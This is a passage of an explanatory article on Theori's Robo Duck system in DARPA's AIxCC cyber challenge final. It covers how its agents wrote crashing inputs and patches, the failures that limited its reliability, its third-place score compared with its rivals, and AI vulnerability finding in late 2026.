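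Agents also write the crashing inputs, the step that Theori's account of the 2024 version leaves out. One agent studies the harness and writes a short Python program, called an encoder, that turns meaningful values such as a username and password into the bytes the harness expects. It can test the encoder by sending a marked string through the project and checking in a debugger that the string reaches the right variable. A second agent then uses the encoder to try to trigger the flaw. It questions two helper agents, one that searches the code and one that runs the debugger, and never reads the source code directly, so its limited context doesn't fill up with details.

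When these agents try an input, Robo Duck passes it to ordinary fuzzers, which change it at random. A failed attempt may be only a byte or two away from a crash, and Theori sometimes saw the fuzzers find the crash before the agent did.

Theori wrote, incorrectly, that no other team had used language models to write proofs directly. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of all seven systems and found agents for this task in five of them. Theori published its post on the day of the results, before it could have studied its rivals' code in any depth.

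The patching agent starts at the same time as the agent that writes inputs. If a proof arrives after the patch is finished, Robo Duck tests the patch against it and restarts the repair if the patch fails.

Theori also found better ways to handle hallucinations. The 2025 version checks the format of each reply and sends any errors back to the model to correct. It gives most agents a few narrow tools instead of a general command line, where a careless search for "main" in the Linux source would return 9 MB of text, more than the model could handle. Choosing these tools took longer than any other part of building the agents.

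### Was Theori "LLM-first" from the outset?

Theori's 2025 claim that it was "LLM-first" from the outset is hard to reconcile with its 2024 description of the semifinal version. "The outset" could mean August 2024, when work on the final version began, since the 2025 post accompanies the release of that code. But Theori explains the choice partly by saying that agents already looked promising for security work when DARPA announced the contest in 2023, which suggests it meant the start of the whole project. In another post from the same day, Theori says that recent advances in models led it to wonder whether agents could imitate human researchers, which suggests the later date.

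In both descriptions, Theori chose not to depend on fuzzing and had language models write the patches. Theori may well have wanted models to run everything from the beginning, then built something more conventional in 2024 because it had so few people and so little computing power. The later claim is compatible with the earlier one as a statement of intent, but it doesn't accurately describe the semifinal program.

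Outsiders agree that the label fits the 2025 version. lkmidas, whose own team had doubted that such an approach could work, called Robo Duck his favourite finalist for innovation. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) overstates the case by saying that Robo Duck turned to fuzzing only when its AI methods failed. The fuzzers found at least one crash before the agents did, so they were almost certainly running alongside them.

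### Robustness

Events in 2025 showed that Theori was right to emphasize robustness. A year after the semifinal, Theori wrote that its overall approach was sound and that the main failures it had needed to fix were in the supporting code, which builds projects, schedules jobs and moves data between machines. Theori has reason to speak well of its own design, and it was describing its tests before the results came out, but the final supports its account.

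Robo Duck was competitive in the first four of the final's seven phases, then almost stopped gaining points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the trouble began with Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Its 47 harnesses took up about 21 GB each once compiled, or roughly 1 TB in all, enough to fill the disks of a system that didn't manage its storage carefully. According to Robo Duck's activity records, its models were also still working on projects from the first phase during the third, so it apparently wasn't cleaning up after finished work. The researchers consider this the most likely explanation but can't confirm it, because teams sent the organisers only selected records.

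Theori's precautions in 2024 had dealt with odd files and nonsensical replies from models, but they did not help against a full disk. The semifinal could hardly have exposed this weakness because its rounds were separate.

After losing whole projects to build errors in the semifinal, 42-b3yond-6ug adopted the motto "Keep It Simple & Stable" and assembled a test set of about 80 bugs in 40 projects. In the final it had the second-highest score for discovery, 70 points to Theori's 58, but only 14 points for patches, because of a bug in the way it submitted them. The team had too little time to apply the semifinal's lesson to its component for choosing and submitting patches. Shortly before the results, lkmidas wrote that his team had built this component very close to the deadline, after the organisers settled the rules on duplicates, and that testing it was a nightmare.

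Trail of Bits rebuilt its system almost from scratch, partly to make it more reliable. In the second rehearsal round, a filename-length problem still stopped the system after 3 of 18 challenges, and in the final its score levelled off after the third phase. Team Atlanta kept scoring in all seven phases and won by a wide margin. The team says the final required "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new methods.

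Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how well a team could have done through reliability alone. Under laboratory conditions, standard fuzzing found 34 of the final's 63 planted vulnerabilities, and a simple patching agent, given working proofs to start from, correctly repaired 31. They conclude that a system that did only this, but reliably, could have finished in the top three. Several of the researchers belong to Team Atlanta, which won the final, and the conclusion reflects well on its victory. The laboratory tests also avoided most of the problems that brought down the finalists' systems. Still, weak methods do not easily explain why strong teams missed so many basic flaws.

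### Third place

Theori came third and won $1.5 million. It said in a press release that Robo Duck found 34 vulnerabilities, which matches Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures. Those figures also imply about 20 correct patches. The scores in the table come from Carney's slides, and the score before the penalty is the sum of its parts.

| Team | Flaws found | Correct patches | Score before accuracy penalty | Final score |
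|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 393.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 220.0 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 227.0 | 210.7 |

Theori found more flaws than Trail of Bits and patched one more, but about 21 of its proofs and 43 of its patches were wrong. The penalty for these errors took 16 points off its score, moving it from 7 points ahead of Trail of Bits to almost 9 behind. Second place paid $3 million, so the errors cost Theori $1.5 million.

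Robo Duck did best on Java, where it scored more discovery points than any other system. This is the strongest evidence for Theori's design. In the laboratory tests, fuzzing alone found 30 of 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, where an input often has to follow a strict format. Theori had also left Infer out of its Java analysis, so language models must have done most of the screening there. The score doesn't show how much the screening contributed and how much the agents that wrote the inputs did.

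Robo Duck also had the lowest cost per point, at $151 compared with $181 for Trail of Bits and $263 for Team Atlanta, according to Trail of Bits (2025). It spent only $11,500 of its $50,000 in model credit, though it might have spent more if it had kept working properly to the end.

Too much changed between the semifinal and the final to attribute Theori's drop from first to third to any one design choice. Theori wrote a new version of its program and moved to newer models, and the organisers changed the projects, the budget and the scoring. The competition was also stiffer, as Theori's six remaining rivals had each had $2 million and a year to improve. Together, the systems found 77% of the known flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal. The two placings also have different sources, since first place is Theori's own claim, based on badges and types of bug, while third place comes from official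 scores.

The final alone can't settle the matter either. Each system had one scored run, and a low score could come from a weak method, a breakdown or a reckless submission strategy. Telling these apart would require running the teams' components on the same platform with equal resources, which Zhang and colleagues considered too expensive for their study. The gap between second and third was also small enough that one more flaw, quickly proved, patched and bundled, could have moved Theori from third to second.

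### The position in late 2026

By late 2026, general-purpose models were finding flaws much faster than people could check and repair them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's public register listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, and the company said human checking was the bottleneck. The register leaves out flaws that companies find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Models can't yet clear the backlog unaided. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models on six complex flaws and found that few of the models' patches were fully correct (*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*).
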